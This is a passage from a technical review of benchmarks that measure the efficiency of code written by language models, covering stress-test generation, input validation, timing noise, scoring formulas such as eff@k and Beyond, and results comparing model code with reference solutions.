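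Yang and colleagues then compared WEDGE with other generators on 33,020 C++ programs for 154 CodeContests problems. They tested two versions of EvalPerf, one with the slowest known solution in the prompt and one with a random solution, and also asked a model directly for a stress-test generator. In the table below, "slowdown" compares how slowly programs ran on the new inputs with how slowly they ran on CodeContests' own tests. The last column gives the share of programs that ran slowest on each method's inputs.

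| Source of the inputs | Mean instructions (millions) | Median instructions (millions) | Mean slowdown | Median slowdown | Slowest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEDGE | 596 | 75 | 363× | 1.65× | 59% |
| Direct prompt | 387 | 60 | 275× | 1.52× | 15% |
| EvalPerf method, slowest solution | 323 | 44 | 146× | 1.63× | 12% |
| EvalPerf method, random solution | 321 | 45 | 166× | 1.54× | 14% |

The mean slowdowns clearly favour WEDGE, but the medians are almost the same, because only a small share of programs became enormously slower. One would expect this if most of the programs were already efficient, since no input within the rules can make an efficient program very slow. The extreme cases matter most for finding slow positives, and they are less one-sided. In 768 cases the directly prompted inputs made a program more than ten times slower than WEDGE's did, while the reverse happened in 311.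 Using both kinds of input would therefore be a better way to catch the worst programs than using only one.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of WEDGE to see what each contributed. Without the inserted if-statements, the mean fell from 596 to 402 million instructions. When they kept the if-statements but used AFL++'s own mutator, it fell to 154 million, about the same as for plain AFL++. Most of the gain comes from WEDGE's mutator, which encodes both the input format and the conditions that make programs slow.

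WEDGE only works on problems that already have tests that differ in how much computation they require, and Yang and colleagues left out problems with fewer than five. It produced tests for 207 of the 300 problems they selected. The fuzzer, AFL++, also limits inputs to one megabyte by default, which Yang and colleagues raised to ten.

### Building on the costliest generators

*TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how efficiently models translate programs between C++, Java and Python. Each problem has a reference solution in all three languages. GPT-4o writes three input generators for each solution, nine per problem, and each generator runs three times, giving up to 27 inputs. Gong and colleagues run the reference solutions on every input and keep ten inputs, five for running time and five for peak memory. They rank the inputs within each language and add up the ranks so that no single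 language dominates.

The method then repeats, and the prompt now includes two of the most effective generators so far, along with the time and memory their inputs took. New inputs replace old ones if they take more resources to process. The loop ends after five rounds, or sooner if a round brings no improvement.

After one round, the ten kept inputs took 0.68 seconds on average and used 67 megabytes at their peak. After five rounds, they took 3.80 seconds and used 721 megabytes. Some of this increase would have happened without feedback, because the ten most demanding of 135 inputs will usually use more time and memory than the ten most demanding of 27. Gong and colleagues do not report a run in which the model wrote the same number of generators without seeing the earlier ones, so it is unknown how much the feedback contributed.

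The loop favours any input that makes the reference solutions run slowly, and the easiest way to do that is to use a bigger input. Such an input may slow every other program just as much. Across the original set of tasks, the stress tests raised the average running time from 0.07 to 5.92 seconds, a factor of about 85. Gong and colleagues then filtered 2,828 translation tasks down to 1,000, and on those the average rose from 0.09 to 0.80 seconds, a factor of 8.9. The heaviest inputs must mostly have belonged to tasks that the filters removed. The largest group of removed tasks, 940 in all, was excluded because the correct translations performed almost alike. Many of the heaviest inputs were therefore probably of little use for telling programs apart.

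Some of the inputs still targeted a specific weakness in the code. One task concerns Stein's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction and halving. When CodeLlama, an open model, translated the program into Python, it moved the halving out of the loop. On small tests, its translation took 0.02 seconds, the same as a translation that kept the halving inside the loop. On 2,147,483,647 and 2,147,483,629, CodeLlama's translation took 11.2 seconds, while the other translation still took 0.02. The two numbers differ by only 18, so a program that just subtracts has to subtract 18 about 119 million times. On two random numbers of that size, it usually needs no more than a few hundred subtractions.

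### Checking that a large input is valid

An input that breaks a problem's rules can make a correct program fail. Stress tests are more likely than ordinary tests to break the rules, because a search for slow inputs pushes towards the problem's limits and may exceed them. For the ax + by = c problem, one of the directly prompted tests used a = 3, b = 5 and c = 10,002, although c may not exceed 10,000. WEDGE's mutator for the same problem set no upper limit on c.

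Large inputs also need expected outputs. The usual way to get them is to check that known-correct solutions agree, as Li and colleagues did for CodeContests. Yang and colleagues ran all the solutions labelled correct for a problem and discarded an input if more than 5% of the results were inconsistent. Some tolerance is reasonable because a few of those solutions may be wrong.

Agreement between solutions becomes harder to use as inputs get more demanding, because slow solutions may not finish. If a timeout counts as disagreement, the check rejects the inputs that expose slow programs. If timeouts don't count, the expected output depends only on the fast solutions, and there may be few of them.

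Agreement also doesn't show that an input obeys the problem's rules. Most correct programs would answer "yes" for 3, 5 and 10,002, since 3 × 3,334 = 10,002, so the invalid input would be kept. Catching it requires an input validator, a script that checks an input against the format and limits in the problem statement. Yang and colleagues had a model write a validator for each problem, tested it on the official inputs, and returned any errors to the model. They obtained 289 validators, 280 at the first attempt, and excluded the problems for which they got none.

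This procedure can detect a validator that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient. All the official inputs are valid, so a validator that accepted everything would pass. Testing validators on a few deliberately invalid inputs as well would reveal those that are too lenient. STGen's contracts have the same weakness, because STGen tests them only on valid inputs.

Large inputs can also make the same program give different answers in different languages. An ordinary integer in C++ or Java usually has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If a sum goes beyond that, the result typically wraps round to a negative number. Python's integers grow as needed. The numbers from 1 to 100,000 add up to 5,000,050,000, so a Python program gives the right total while the same program in C++, with ordinary integers, gives a wrong one. Gong and colleagues drop every input on which the three reference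 solutions crash or disagree, which removes such cases but also some of the largest inputs. The larger number in the example of Stein's algorithm is exactly the 32-bit maximum. For 362 of the 2,828 tasks (13%), no valid set of stress tests was left.

### What the methods cost and achieve

| Method | Who writes the generator | Worst case or size | Needs a slow program to aim at? | Cost | Measured effect |
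|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizing a Synthesizer, Liu and colleagues | An open model with 33 billion parameters | Worst case first, then size | No, but a pool of correct solutions sets the size | 16 generators per task, with runs of up to 20 seconds | 121 usable tasks, against 25 with existing tests |
| STGen, Peng and colleagues | A language model, guided by a contract | Mainly size | No | 20 tests per problem; invalid ones stop early | Variation between Llama 3.1 programs up from 19% to 27% on functions and from 15.7% to 17.6% on contest programs |
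| WEDGE, Yang and colleagues | A model writes the conditions and the mutator; a fuzzer finds the inputs | Worst case of a particular program | It needs a program with both cheap and costly inputs | An hour of fuzzing per program, plus the model's work | 1.8 times the mean instructions of the EvalPerf method; slowest on 59% of programs |
| Feedback loop, Gong and colleagues | GPT-4o, shown its best earlier generators | Whatever costs the reference solutions most | No | Up to 45 generators and 135 inputs per problem, run in three languages | 8.9 times the running time and 3.4 times the memory on the selected tasks |

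The effects in the last column can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things on different problems. The only direct comparison is by Yang and colleagues, who adapted the EvalPerf method to contest problems it was not built for. WEDGE also had the advantage of studying individual programs, up to ten per problem, whereas a single generator has to work for every program. This makes WEDGE good for auditing programs that a test suite has already accepted. It is much less practical for a dataset with tens of thousands of problems, because ten hours of fuzzing per problem would add up to hundreds of thousands of machine-hours.

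### Inputs that fill memory

Of these four methods, only the one by Gong and colleagues selects inputs for how much memory they use. STGen and WEDGE rank inputs by instruction count, which is a poor guide to memory use because a program can reuse the same small block of memory for billions of steps. EvalPerf stops enlarging the input when a solution reaches a 16-gigabyte memory limit, which can also keep the inputs for timing small. If one solution in the pool builds a table with an eight-byte entry for every pair of items, it needs 8.6 gigabytes for 32,768 items and 34 gigabytes for twice as many. All the other solutions are then tested on only 32,768 items too.

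On the 1,000 tasks that Gong and colleagues kept, the stress tests raised average peak memory from 24 to 83 megabytes. That is enough to show that one translation uses more memory than another, but the average test would not push a program over a limit like the 256 megabytes allowed in the Codeforces problem described earlier.

Making the input larger is a crude way to raise memory use, because the input itself takes up space. A million integers in a Python list can occupy more than 30 megabytes before any processing begins, whichever program stores them. A better memory test is a small input that makes a wasteful program build something large. For example, a list of 10,000 integers takes less than half a megabyte, but a table with an eight-byte entry for every pair of them takes 800 megabytes.

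## How running time is measured and turned into a score

Even when an input is heavy enough to expose a slow program, an evaluator still has to measure the running time and turn it into a score, and either step can make slow code look fast.

### Why identical programs get different times

The same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced PIE, a dataset of over 77,000 pairs of C++ programs in which the second program is a later, faster solution by the same person to the same contest problem. To measure timing noise, the researchers also timed 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a benchmarking tool.

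For each pair they calculated the speedup, which is the first program's time divided by the second's. It should have been 1 but averaged 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. Peng and colleagues cite a factor of 1.91, which matches the figure for the top 5%, so it describes the most extreme pairs rather than a typical one.

The average measured speedup of 1.12 between identical programs means 10.7% less running time. Shypula and colleagues kept an edit for PIE if it cut the running time by more than 10%, so with timings like these, even an average pair of identical programs would have passed as an improvement.

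Part of the excess comes from averaging ratios. If a program takes one second on one run and two seconds on another, the speedup is 2 or 0.5 depending on which run comes first, and the average of those is 1.25. But the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.36, so noise that affects both programs alike can raise the average to about 1.06 at most. The first program in each pair probably also ran under slightly worse conditions, perhaps because it always ran first.

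Published running times can also differ for identical code. PIE's programs come from CodeNet, a large collection of contest submissions with recorded running times. Shypula and colleagues found that several people had submitted identical template code for one problem, but CodeNet recorded one copy as 2.44 times as fast as another. They discarded CodeNet's times and measured every program again.

Timing noise distorts scores more when researchers sample several programs and keep the fastest, as is common in work on code optimisation. If the timings of one program scatter by 10% around their mean, the fastest of eight timings is on average about 14% below it. A model that returned the original program eight times would then appear to have sped it up. A common scoring rule adds to this distortion by counting any program slower than the original as a speedup of 1. The rule is reasonable because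 a user could keep the original, but it prevents slow timings from cancelling out fast ones.

### Repeated runs, instruction counts and simulated processors

The simplest remedy is to run each test several times. Qiu and colleagues run each test six times and combine the timings with the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which averages every pair of timings and takes the median of those averages. Suppose the six timings are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.02, 1.03 and 2.00 seconds, and the last was slow because another process interfered. The mean is 1.18 seconds, but the estimator gives 1.02.

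Repeating the measurement can't correct for a machine that stays slow throughout, such as a busy cloud server. The usual fix is to time a reference solution on the same machine and score the program relative to it. If the machine runs at half speed, both times double and their ratio stays the same. Qiu and colleagues also use the reference solution's time on each problem's slowest test to calibrate the generated programs' times.

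Liu and colleagues count the instructions the processor executes instead of measuring elapsed time. Modern processors have built-in counters for this, which a program can read with little overhead. Repeated counts differ by at most a few hundred instructions, while most computations in EvalPerf use billions.

An instruction count only approximates running time, because some instructions take much longer than others. Fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers that are already in the processor. A program that reads scattered entries in a large table may be far slower than another program with the same count. Counts also vary between types of processor and versions of the software. EvalPerf reduces this problem by running its reference programs on the same machine as the program being scored. When Liu and colleagues scored three models on four computers,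 from a desktop to a server, each model's scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.4% of their mean.

Shypula and colleagues took a third approach and ran every program on gem5, software that simulates a processor in detail. A deterministic program takes the same simulated time on every run, and anyone can repeat the measurement without owning the processor. *ECO* (2025), a later method for making programs faster with language models, still uses gem5 for this reason.

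Simulation, however, is far slower than running the program directly. Labelling PIE took more than 42.8 million simulations, and Shypula and colleagues left out tests that took more than two minutes in gem5. Their times are therefore exact but exclude some of the heaviest inputs. Liu and colleagues add that simulated times do not necessarily match those of a physical machine, and that gem5 is awkward to use with interpreted languages such as Python.

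Exact timing also can't show whether a speedup is worth having. Shypula and colleagues examined 120 programs their best model rewrote, and in 10 of them the speedup came from declaring smaller arrays. A program that reserves space for 1,000 items instead of 100,000 runs faster on small tests, but it may crash on the larger inputs the problem allows.

### When the harness stops a program

The test harness stops any program that reaches the time limit and records the limit as its running time. The true time could be anything longer, and none of these methods measures it. Statisticians call such data right-censored.

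Suppose the limit is 10 seconds, and a program needs 2 seconds on one input, 6 on a second and an hour on a third. The third run is recorded as 10 seconds, so the recorded times average 6 seconds, while the true average is about 20 minutes. The recorded average would be the same if the program looped forever on the third input.

Speedups have the same flaw if a stopped program's running time is recorded as the time limit. Qiu and colleagues set the limit at twice the slowest run of the expert's reference solution. On that slowest test, a program stuck in an infinite loop would get a speedup of 0.5, as if it were half as fast as the reference solution. Qiu and colleagues write that earlier benchmarks, including EffiBench, used the times of stopped runs without correcting them.

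They also ranked the models by this kind of speedup and by their own score, which gives a stopped run zero. GPT-4 came second by their score but fourth by speedup, behind two open models, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. They call the speedup ranking unreasonable and attribute it to the stopped runs. That is plausible, but the two measures differ in other ways too. The speedup averages over the tests at each input size, while their score uses the slowest test. The three models were also within 0.05 of each other on a scale where 1 is the expert's level, so a small change in the formula could have reordered them.

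### ENAMEL's levels and eff@k

In ENAMEL, each problem has tests at four levels. Level 0 has eight small tests to check for wrong answers. Levels 1, 2 and 3 have four tests each, with larger inputs at each level. All the levels of a problem share one time limit, T.

A program that gives a wrong answer on any test, or fails level 0 in some other way, scores zero for the whole problem. If a correct program exceeds the time limit at a higher level, it scores zero for that level and all later ones, which the harness skips. The program still counts as correct in pass@k.

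The benchmark includes smaller levels because most programs would get the same result on large inputs alone. For the Fibonacci problem, level 0 goes up to n = 10, which the recursive program can handle. Level 1 goes up to 30, where that program makes 2.7 million calls and runs out of time, but a simple loop passes. Level 2 goes up to 9,000, which is too much for the loop. If the benchmark used only n = 9,000, both programs would time out, and the score would not show that the loop is far faster.

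Level 3 goes up to 10,000. Qiu and colleagues intend it to separate two methods that both need about log n steps, one of which does more work per step. Raising n from 9,000 to 10,000 increases log n by about 1%, so the slower method can pass one level and fail the next only if it is very close to the limit. A little timing noise could change the result.

For each of levels 1 to 3, the score is

level score = (T − t)⁺ / (T − t*),

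where t is the program's time on the slowest test of that level and t* is the reference solution's time on its own slowest test. The small plus sign means that a negative result becomes zero. A program as fast as the reference scores 1, a faster one scores more than 1, and one that takes T or longer scores 0. The true time of a stopped run therefore doesn't matter, because every time beyond the limit gives the same score.

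Using the slowest test also prevents easy inputs from hiding a hard one, such as a large prime among even numbers.

The program's score for the problem is a weighted average of its level scores. Qiu and colleagues give levels 1 and 2 a weight of 3 each and level 3 a weight of 4. The table below shows the calculation for two invented programs, assuming equal weights, a limit of 10 seconds and a reference solution that takes half a second at every level.

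| Level | Program A: time | Program A: score | Program B: time | Program B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 0.842 | 6 s | 0.421 |
| 2 | 6 s | 0.421 | 6 s | 0.421 |
| 3 | stopped at 10 s | 0 | 6 s | 0.421 |
| Average | | 0.421 | | 0.421 |

Program A's first score is (10 − 2) / (10 − 0.5) = 0.842, and the other scores are calculated the same way. Program A takes 4 times as long as the reference at level 1, 12 times as long at level 2 and at least 20 times as long at level 3, which suggests that it is asymptotically slower. Program B takes 12 times as long at every level, which is a constant-factor slowdown. Their final scores are identical, so this score cannot distinguish the two kinds of slowness. With the benchmark's own weights, Program A would score 0.379 and Program B still 0.421, but neither number would show which kind of slowdown the program has. That information is in the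 times at each level and is lost when the level scores are averaged.

The limit in this example is 20 times the reference's running time, but ENAMEL's is twice the reference's slowest run. In the example that would be one second, and both programs would score zero. On the test where the reference is slowest, any program that takes at least twice as long scores zero for that level, even if it uses the same algorithm. When Qiu and colleagues raised the limit from 1.5 to 3.5 times the reference's slowest run, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.42 to 0.54.

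The two kinds of slowness are studied separately by classifying problems instead of programs. One group has 20 problems where the best algorithm's running time can grow much more slowly with input size than the obvious algorithm's. The other has 75 problems where careful implementation makes a large difference to speed. A low score on the first group suggests poor algorithms, though clumsy code can also lower the score.

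The last step is to go from the scores of single programs to a score for a model. Qiu and colleagues define eff@k as the expected best score among k sampled programs. Given n sampled programs, with their scores sorted from lowest to highest as e(1), e(2), …, e(n), the estimate for one problem is

eff@k = Σ [C(r−1, k−1) / C(n, k)] × e(r), summed over r from k to n.

The fraction is the probability that the program in position r is the best of k drawn at random. This happens when the draw includes that program and the other k−1 come from the r−1 programs below it. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same result as pass@k.

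Suppose a model writes four programs for a problem. One is wrong, one is right but runs out of time at level 1, one scores 0.421 and one matches the reference. Their scores are 0, 0, 0.421 and 1. The estimate of eff@1 is the mean, 0.355. For eff@2, there are six possible pairs, and each counts the higher of its two scores. That score is 1 in three pairs, 0.421 in two and 0 in one, so eff@2 is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.421) / 6 = 0.640. For the same four programs, pass@1 is 0.75 and pass@2 is 1.

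Averaging over every possible draw of k programs also makes the estimate vary less than scoring a single draw. For Llama 3 70B, with 100 samples per problem and k = 10, averaging reduced the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.08.

### Ranking a program among reference programs

Liu and colleagues also object to speedups because one very large speedup can outweigh slowdowns on almost every other task in the average. This would be a problem even if every program finished and every timing were exact. Suppose model A's code takes twice as long as model B's on 99 tasks but is 100 times as fast on the last one. A's average speedup over B is (99 × 0.5 + 100) / 100 = 1.495, so A appears to write faster code.

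B's average speedup over A is also above 1, at (99 × 2 + 0.01) / 100 = 1.98, so each model appears faster than the other. The same flaw in averaging ratios inflated the results for identical programs. A geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 ratios and takes the hundredth root, removes the contradiction. It gives 0.53 for A over B and 1.90 for B over A.

EvalPerf uses ranks instead. For each task, Liu and colleagues counted the instructions that each correct model-written program in their pool executed on a demanding input, then sorted the programs from slowest to fastest. They started a new cluster wherever the count dropped sharply from one program to the next. The drop must exceed 20% plus a margin that is larger for short runs. This threshold is about 20% for a program that executes a billion instructions, 30% for a million, and more than 100% for 15,000, so programs that short never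 form separate clusters.

The benchmark keeps the slowest program from each cluster as a reference. It also records the share of all the sampled programs that are in that cluster or a slower one. A new program's Differential Performance Score is the share that belongs to the fastest reference it beats. For example, suppose a task has 100 sampled programs in four clusters:

| Cluster | Programs | Instructions executed by its reference | Share in this or a slower cluster |
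|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 billion | 40% |
| 2 | 30 | 1 billion | 70% |
| 3 | 20 | 500 million | 90% |
| 4 | 10 | 100 million | 100% |

A new program that executes 600 million instructions beats the references of the first two clusters but not the third, so it scores 70%. A second version of the score ignores cluster size and gives the program 50% for beating two of the four references. GPT-4 Turbo leads on the first version, but the much smaller DeepSeekCoder-6.7B leads on the second.

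Every task's score lies between 0 and 100%, so no single task can dominate the average. Stopped runs can also be scored, since any program slower than the slowest reference scores 0 however long it would have taken. The drawback is that programs with very different instruction counts can get the same score. In this example, a program with 510 million instructions and one with 990 million both score 70%. A score of 100% only means that a program beats the reference from the fastest cluster of model-written programs. If none of those models found the best algorithm, a program can score 100% without using it.

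The score also doesn't show whether a program is asymptotically slower. Each task is timed at only one input size, and a gap between two clusters can come from a better algorithm or from a more efficient implementation of the same one. For example, the two triple-loop programs for the three-number problem would probably fall into different clusters, although they have the same growth rate. Two programs with different growth rates would also share a cluster if they performed about the same at the chosen size.

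EvalPerf scores only correct programs, whereas ENAMEL gives incorrect programs a score of zero. A model that solves only the easiest tasks could therefore do well on EvalPerf. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues compare two models only on tasks that both can solve.

### Mercury's position between the fastest and slowest solutions

Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, compare generated programs with past submissions to LeetCode, a website for practising programming problems. Their benchmark has 256 Python tasks with an average of 18.4 collected solutions each. They run all the solutions on their own machine, so the comparison doesn't depend on times recorded elsewhere. For a generated program with running time r, the score on one task is

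(slowest − r) / (slowest − fastest),

where "slowest" and "fastest" are the longest and shortest running times among the collected solutions. A program outside that range gets the score of the nearer end, 0 or 1. The benchmark's overall score, called Beyond, is the average over all tasks and sampled programs. A program that fails a test, takes more than 30 seconds or uses more than 2,048 megabytes of memory scores 0, so a stopped run earns nothing.

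Beyond measures how far a program's running time is from that of the slowest solution, as a fraction of the range between the slowest and the fastest. Du and colleagues describe it as a runtime percentile, and *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), which reports a recent coding model's results on Mercury, also calls it percentile-based. But a percentile is the share of solutions that a program beats, and the two measures agree only if the solutions' running times are spread evenly across the range. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an even spread and that real running times are more complicated.

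A single very slow solution can make the percentile and the Beyond score differ widely. Suppose a task has ten solutions, nine of which take 100, 110, 120, up to 180 milliseconds, while the tenth takes 5,000. A generated program that takes 190 milliseconds beats only one of the ten, so its percentile is 10. Its Beyond score is (5,000 − 190) / (5,000 − 100) = 0.98. Without the slowest solution, its Beyond score would be 0. Tasks have an average of 18 solutions and a minimum of two, so a single submission can have a large influence.

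The opposite problem arises if all the solutions are about equally fast. If they range from 100 to 110 milliseconds, a 5-millisecond error in one timing changes the score by 0.5. EvalPerf leaves out such tasks by requiring at least four clusters, but Mercury has no such rule.

Machine speed has less effect on Beyond scores. Du and colleagues tested two models with a quarter, half and all of a processor core, and the scores stayed consistent. But a program's score still depends on its total time over one set of tests, so Beyond can't separate a worse algorithm from a slower implementation. On LeetCode's sorting problem, for example, a quadratic sort took 5,714 milliseconds on 100 tests and quicksort took 121. Someone who knows the two algorithms can explain the difference, but two programs with the same growth rate could produce the same times if one took about 47 times as long on inputs of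 every size.

### Inferring the growth rate

To identify an asymptotic gap, an evaluator has to see how running time changes with input size. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) describes a framework that runs a program and infers its time and space complexity, meaning how fast its running time and memory use grow. The benchmark includes 3,105 CodeContests problems and complexity labels for 1,190,250 solutions.

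In three separate tasks, models predict the complexity of a given solution, write a program with a required complexity, and try to lower the coefficient of the complexity curve. The coefficient is the constant that multiplies the growth rate, such as the 6 in 6n³, and the benchmark compares it with the coefficients of human solutions. Of the four benchmarks, only this one scores the growth rate and the coefficient separately.

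The arithmetic behind such an inference is simple in the easiest case. If the running time is roughly a × n^b, then multiplying the input size by some factor multiplies the time by that factor to the power b. Measurements at two sizes therefore give

b = log(t₂ / t₁) / log(n₂ / n₁).

In the three-number problem, when the list grows from 100 to 2,000 numbers, the hash-set program's count rises from 4,950 to 1,999,000, so b = 2.00. The nested loops go from 161,700 to about 1.33 billion, so b = 3.01. The HumanEval+ solution goes from one million to eight billion, so b is exactly 3. The last two programs therefore have the same growth rate, and the factor of about six between their counts is in the coefficient.

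Small inputs make the estimate less accurate. When the list grows from 6 to 20 numbers, the number of triples the nested loops check rises from 20 to 1,140, which gives b = 3.36. With actual timings, start-up time would distort the estimate even more.

Some growth rates are also hard to tell apart at any practical size. If the input doubles from one million items to two million, the running time of an n-step program doubles, and that of an (n log n)-step program grows by a factor of 2.1. A timing error of 5% can hide the difference, so telling them apart requires a wide range of input sizes or a very steady measure, such as an instruction count. Telling n² from n³ is much easier, because doubling the input multiplies n² by four and n³ by eight.

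Qiu and colleagues are sceptical of curve fitting in general and consider it infeasible in practice to tell a high-degree polynomial from an exponential function. One of their examples is a primality algorithm whose running time grows roughly as the twelfth power of log n. This eventually grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, but around n = 1,000 it grows about as fast as n^1.7, so a fit to small inputs would seriously misjudge it. The objection matters less for ordinary contest problems, where the usual question is whether a program takes n, n² or n³ steps.

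They don't expect language models to do better by reading the code. They mention the splay tree, a data structure that rearranges itself with each use. An operation on it seems to take time proportional to the number of items, but careful analysis shows that the average time over many operations grows only with the logarithm of that number. Running the program can reveal this when a quick reading would not, if the test performs enough operations.

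A fitted curve describes only the inputs that were timed. For the brute-force text search described earlier, a curve fitted to running times on random texts would miss the worst case. Many problems also have more than one input size, such as the length of the text and the length of the pattern. If a test lengthened the text but kept the pattern at ten letters, running time would grow only in proportion to the text's length, even on the hardest texts.

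## How much slower generated code is than reference solutions

Most efficiency benchmarks don't record how running time grows with input size, so there is little direct evidence on how often models choose a worse algorithm. Most of it comes from one benchmark.

### How often the algorithm is worse

In *BigO(Bench)*, Chambon, Roziere and colleagues tested 14 models on 311 contest problems. They used the framework described in the previous section to sort the human solutions to each problem into classes by growth rate. Each model attempted the problems once with no mention of speed and once with a required growth rate in the prompt. The table below gives the share of programs that were correct without the requirement, and the share that were correct and in the slowest-growing class when the prompt required that class. The last column divides the second share by the first.

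| Model | Correct | Correct and in the best class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (never given the requirement) | 30.3% | 19.0% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 25.7% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 30.2% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.3% | 27.0% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0% | 43.5% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1% | 46.5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra | 80.0% | 51.8% | 65% |

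For most of these models, the drop may have occurred either because correct programs were in a worse class or because the extra requirement led the model to write wrong programs. Llama 3.1 70B, the baseline, never saw the requirement, so its row is the easiest to interpret. About 37% of its correct programs missed the best class.

Some of those misses are labelling errors. People who checked 125 of the framework's time labels agreed with 84% of them. At that accuracy, the framework would have put about 84% of Llama's correct programs in the best class if they all belonged there, but it put only 63% there. If it never put a slower program in the best class by mistake, the true share would be about 75%. Any such mistakes would lower that share, so at least a quarter of the correct programs would be asymptotically slower. This estimate assumes the framework is as accurate on model-written programs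 as on the human-written ones in the check. It may be less accurate on new code, because Chambon and colleagues had already filtered out human solutions with unstable labels.

The rate of a quarter also doesn't apply to programming problems in general, because Chambon and colleagues chose the 311 problems from a pool of 3,105, keeping only those whose human solutions fall into more than one complexity class. On a problem where nearly everyone writes a linear-time program, a model has little opportunity to do worse. The framework also ignores each contest's limits and enlarges inputs up to 3,000 times. If a problem never has more than 100 items, a quadratic program still counts as a miss, although it would finish instantly on every permitted input. Many of the misses may therefore not be slow positives.

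The same paper's introduction contrasts DeepSeek-R1's success rate of over 70% on contest problems with 4.8% under "specific complexity constraints". The lower figure is easy to misread, because a problem counts towards it only if the model writes a correct program for every complexity class found among the problem's human solutions, including the slow ones. A model that always wrote the fastest program would fail. Chambon and colleagues found that models did worse when asked for a slower class than for the best one. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, tended to return the optimal solution anyway, although they could have met the request by, for example, adding an unnecessary sort to a linear-time program.

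The results for memory are similar. When the prompt set no requirement, 65.9% of Qwen3 32B's programs were correct. When the prompt demanded the best memory class, 39.6% were both correct and in that class. The baseline's figures were 30.1% and 17.8%.

Chambon and colleagues also compared constant factors. For each problem and complexity class, they took the model's best program out of 20 attempts and ranked its coefficient among those of human solutions with the same growth rate. On problems that six of the models all solved, Qwen3 32B's best program beat 80% of the human solutions, and GPT-4o's beat 71%. These rankings do not show that a typical program by these models is better implemented than a typical human one, because taking the best of 20 is a large advantage. The best of 20 human solutions picked at random would beat about 95% of the rest.

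All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, but the AlgoBench results mentioned earlier show the same problem in more recent ones.

### How much longer the programs run

The first efficiency benchmarks appeared in 2024. In *EffiBench* (2024), most model-written code for LeetCode problems was less efficient than the canonical solutions. Qiu and colleagues concluded that models wrote less efficient code than an expert, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring about half as high. Liu and colleagues found that larger models did not reliably write faster code and concluded that "the scaling law fails to account for code efficiency" (quoted in the review *Beyond Passing Tests*, 2026).

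In *EffiBench-X*, Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages: Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. They collected 623 contest problems, favouring ones published after October 2023 so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Each problem has a reference solution that a contest site accepted and 100 test inputs from a generator written by a model. Programs may use up to 10 seconds and 1,024 megabytes of memory.

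A passing program's score is the reference solution's running time divided by its own, with a maximum of 1. A program that fails any test scores 0. Qwen3-32B had the highest average of the 26 models, 62%, which Qing and colleagues describe as a percentage of human efficiency. But nearly 30% of its programs failed and scored 0, so the average reflects wrong code as well as slow code. Dividing this average by the share of programs that passed gives the average for passing programs alone, shown in the last column below.

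| Model | Programs that passed | Average score | Average among passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 47.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8% | 61.3% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 62.2% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.2% | 47.8% | 85% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 50.5% | 48.4% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 24.5% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 16.3% | 44% |

If all of a model's programs were slower than the reference solutions by the same factor, a score of 62% would mean that they took 1.6 times as long, and 88% would mean 1.14 times as long. Neither number is quite right for Qwen3-32B. The 88% leaves out correct programs that ran for more than 10 seconds, because they count as failures.

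The cap of 1, by contrast, makes models look slower. Suppose a model's programs are twice as fast as the reference solutions on half the problems and take twice as long on the rest. The model is neither faster nor slower overall, but it scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75%.

Qing and colleagues report that larger models in a family tend to write more efficient code, but dividing the average score by the pass rate reverses this trend in two families. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model, the average score rises from 24% to 37%, but the pass rate rises from 26% to 40%, and the average among passing programs falls from 95% to 92%. In the Gemma 3 family, the average among passing programs falls from 57% to 50%. The larger models mainly solve more problems, and the additional problems are probably harder, with more room for a slow solution. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that model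 size does not explain efficiency.

GPT-4o's passing programs average 78% in Python but only 33% in C++, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average 83% and 53%. Worse algorithms alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference, since a model that knows a good algorithm for a problem should be able to use it in either language. One possible explanation is that the models use C++ clumsily. Another is that Python takes longer to start, which adds the same time to both the generated program and the reference solution and pushes the ratio of their running times towards 1.

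The reference solutions also differ between languages, because some of the "human" programs are a model's translations. Where Qing and colleagues found no human solution in a language, they had OpenAI's o3-mini translate one from another language without changing the algorithm. These translations may not be what an expert in that language would have written.

The evidence on memory is less consistent. In EffiBench-X, the same division gives 96% for the peak memory of Qwen3-32B's passing programs and 98% for GPT-4o's, so these programs used barely more memory than the references. But *BEST*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, tested 50 models on 440 tasks and found them especially weak at reducing memory use. Its tasks consist of subtasks with different resource limits. Experts wrote reference solutions that trade off time and memory in different ways, and the benchmark's score, dual@k,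 covers both. The two results are compatible if accepted contest solutions are no better optimized for memory than the models' programs. Contest sites only require a program to stay under the memory limit, whereas some of the experts in BEST were trying to use as little memory as possible.

### Current models compared with one another

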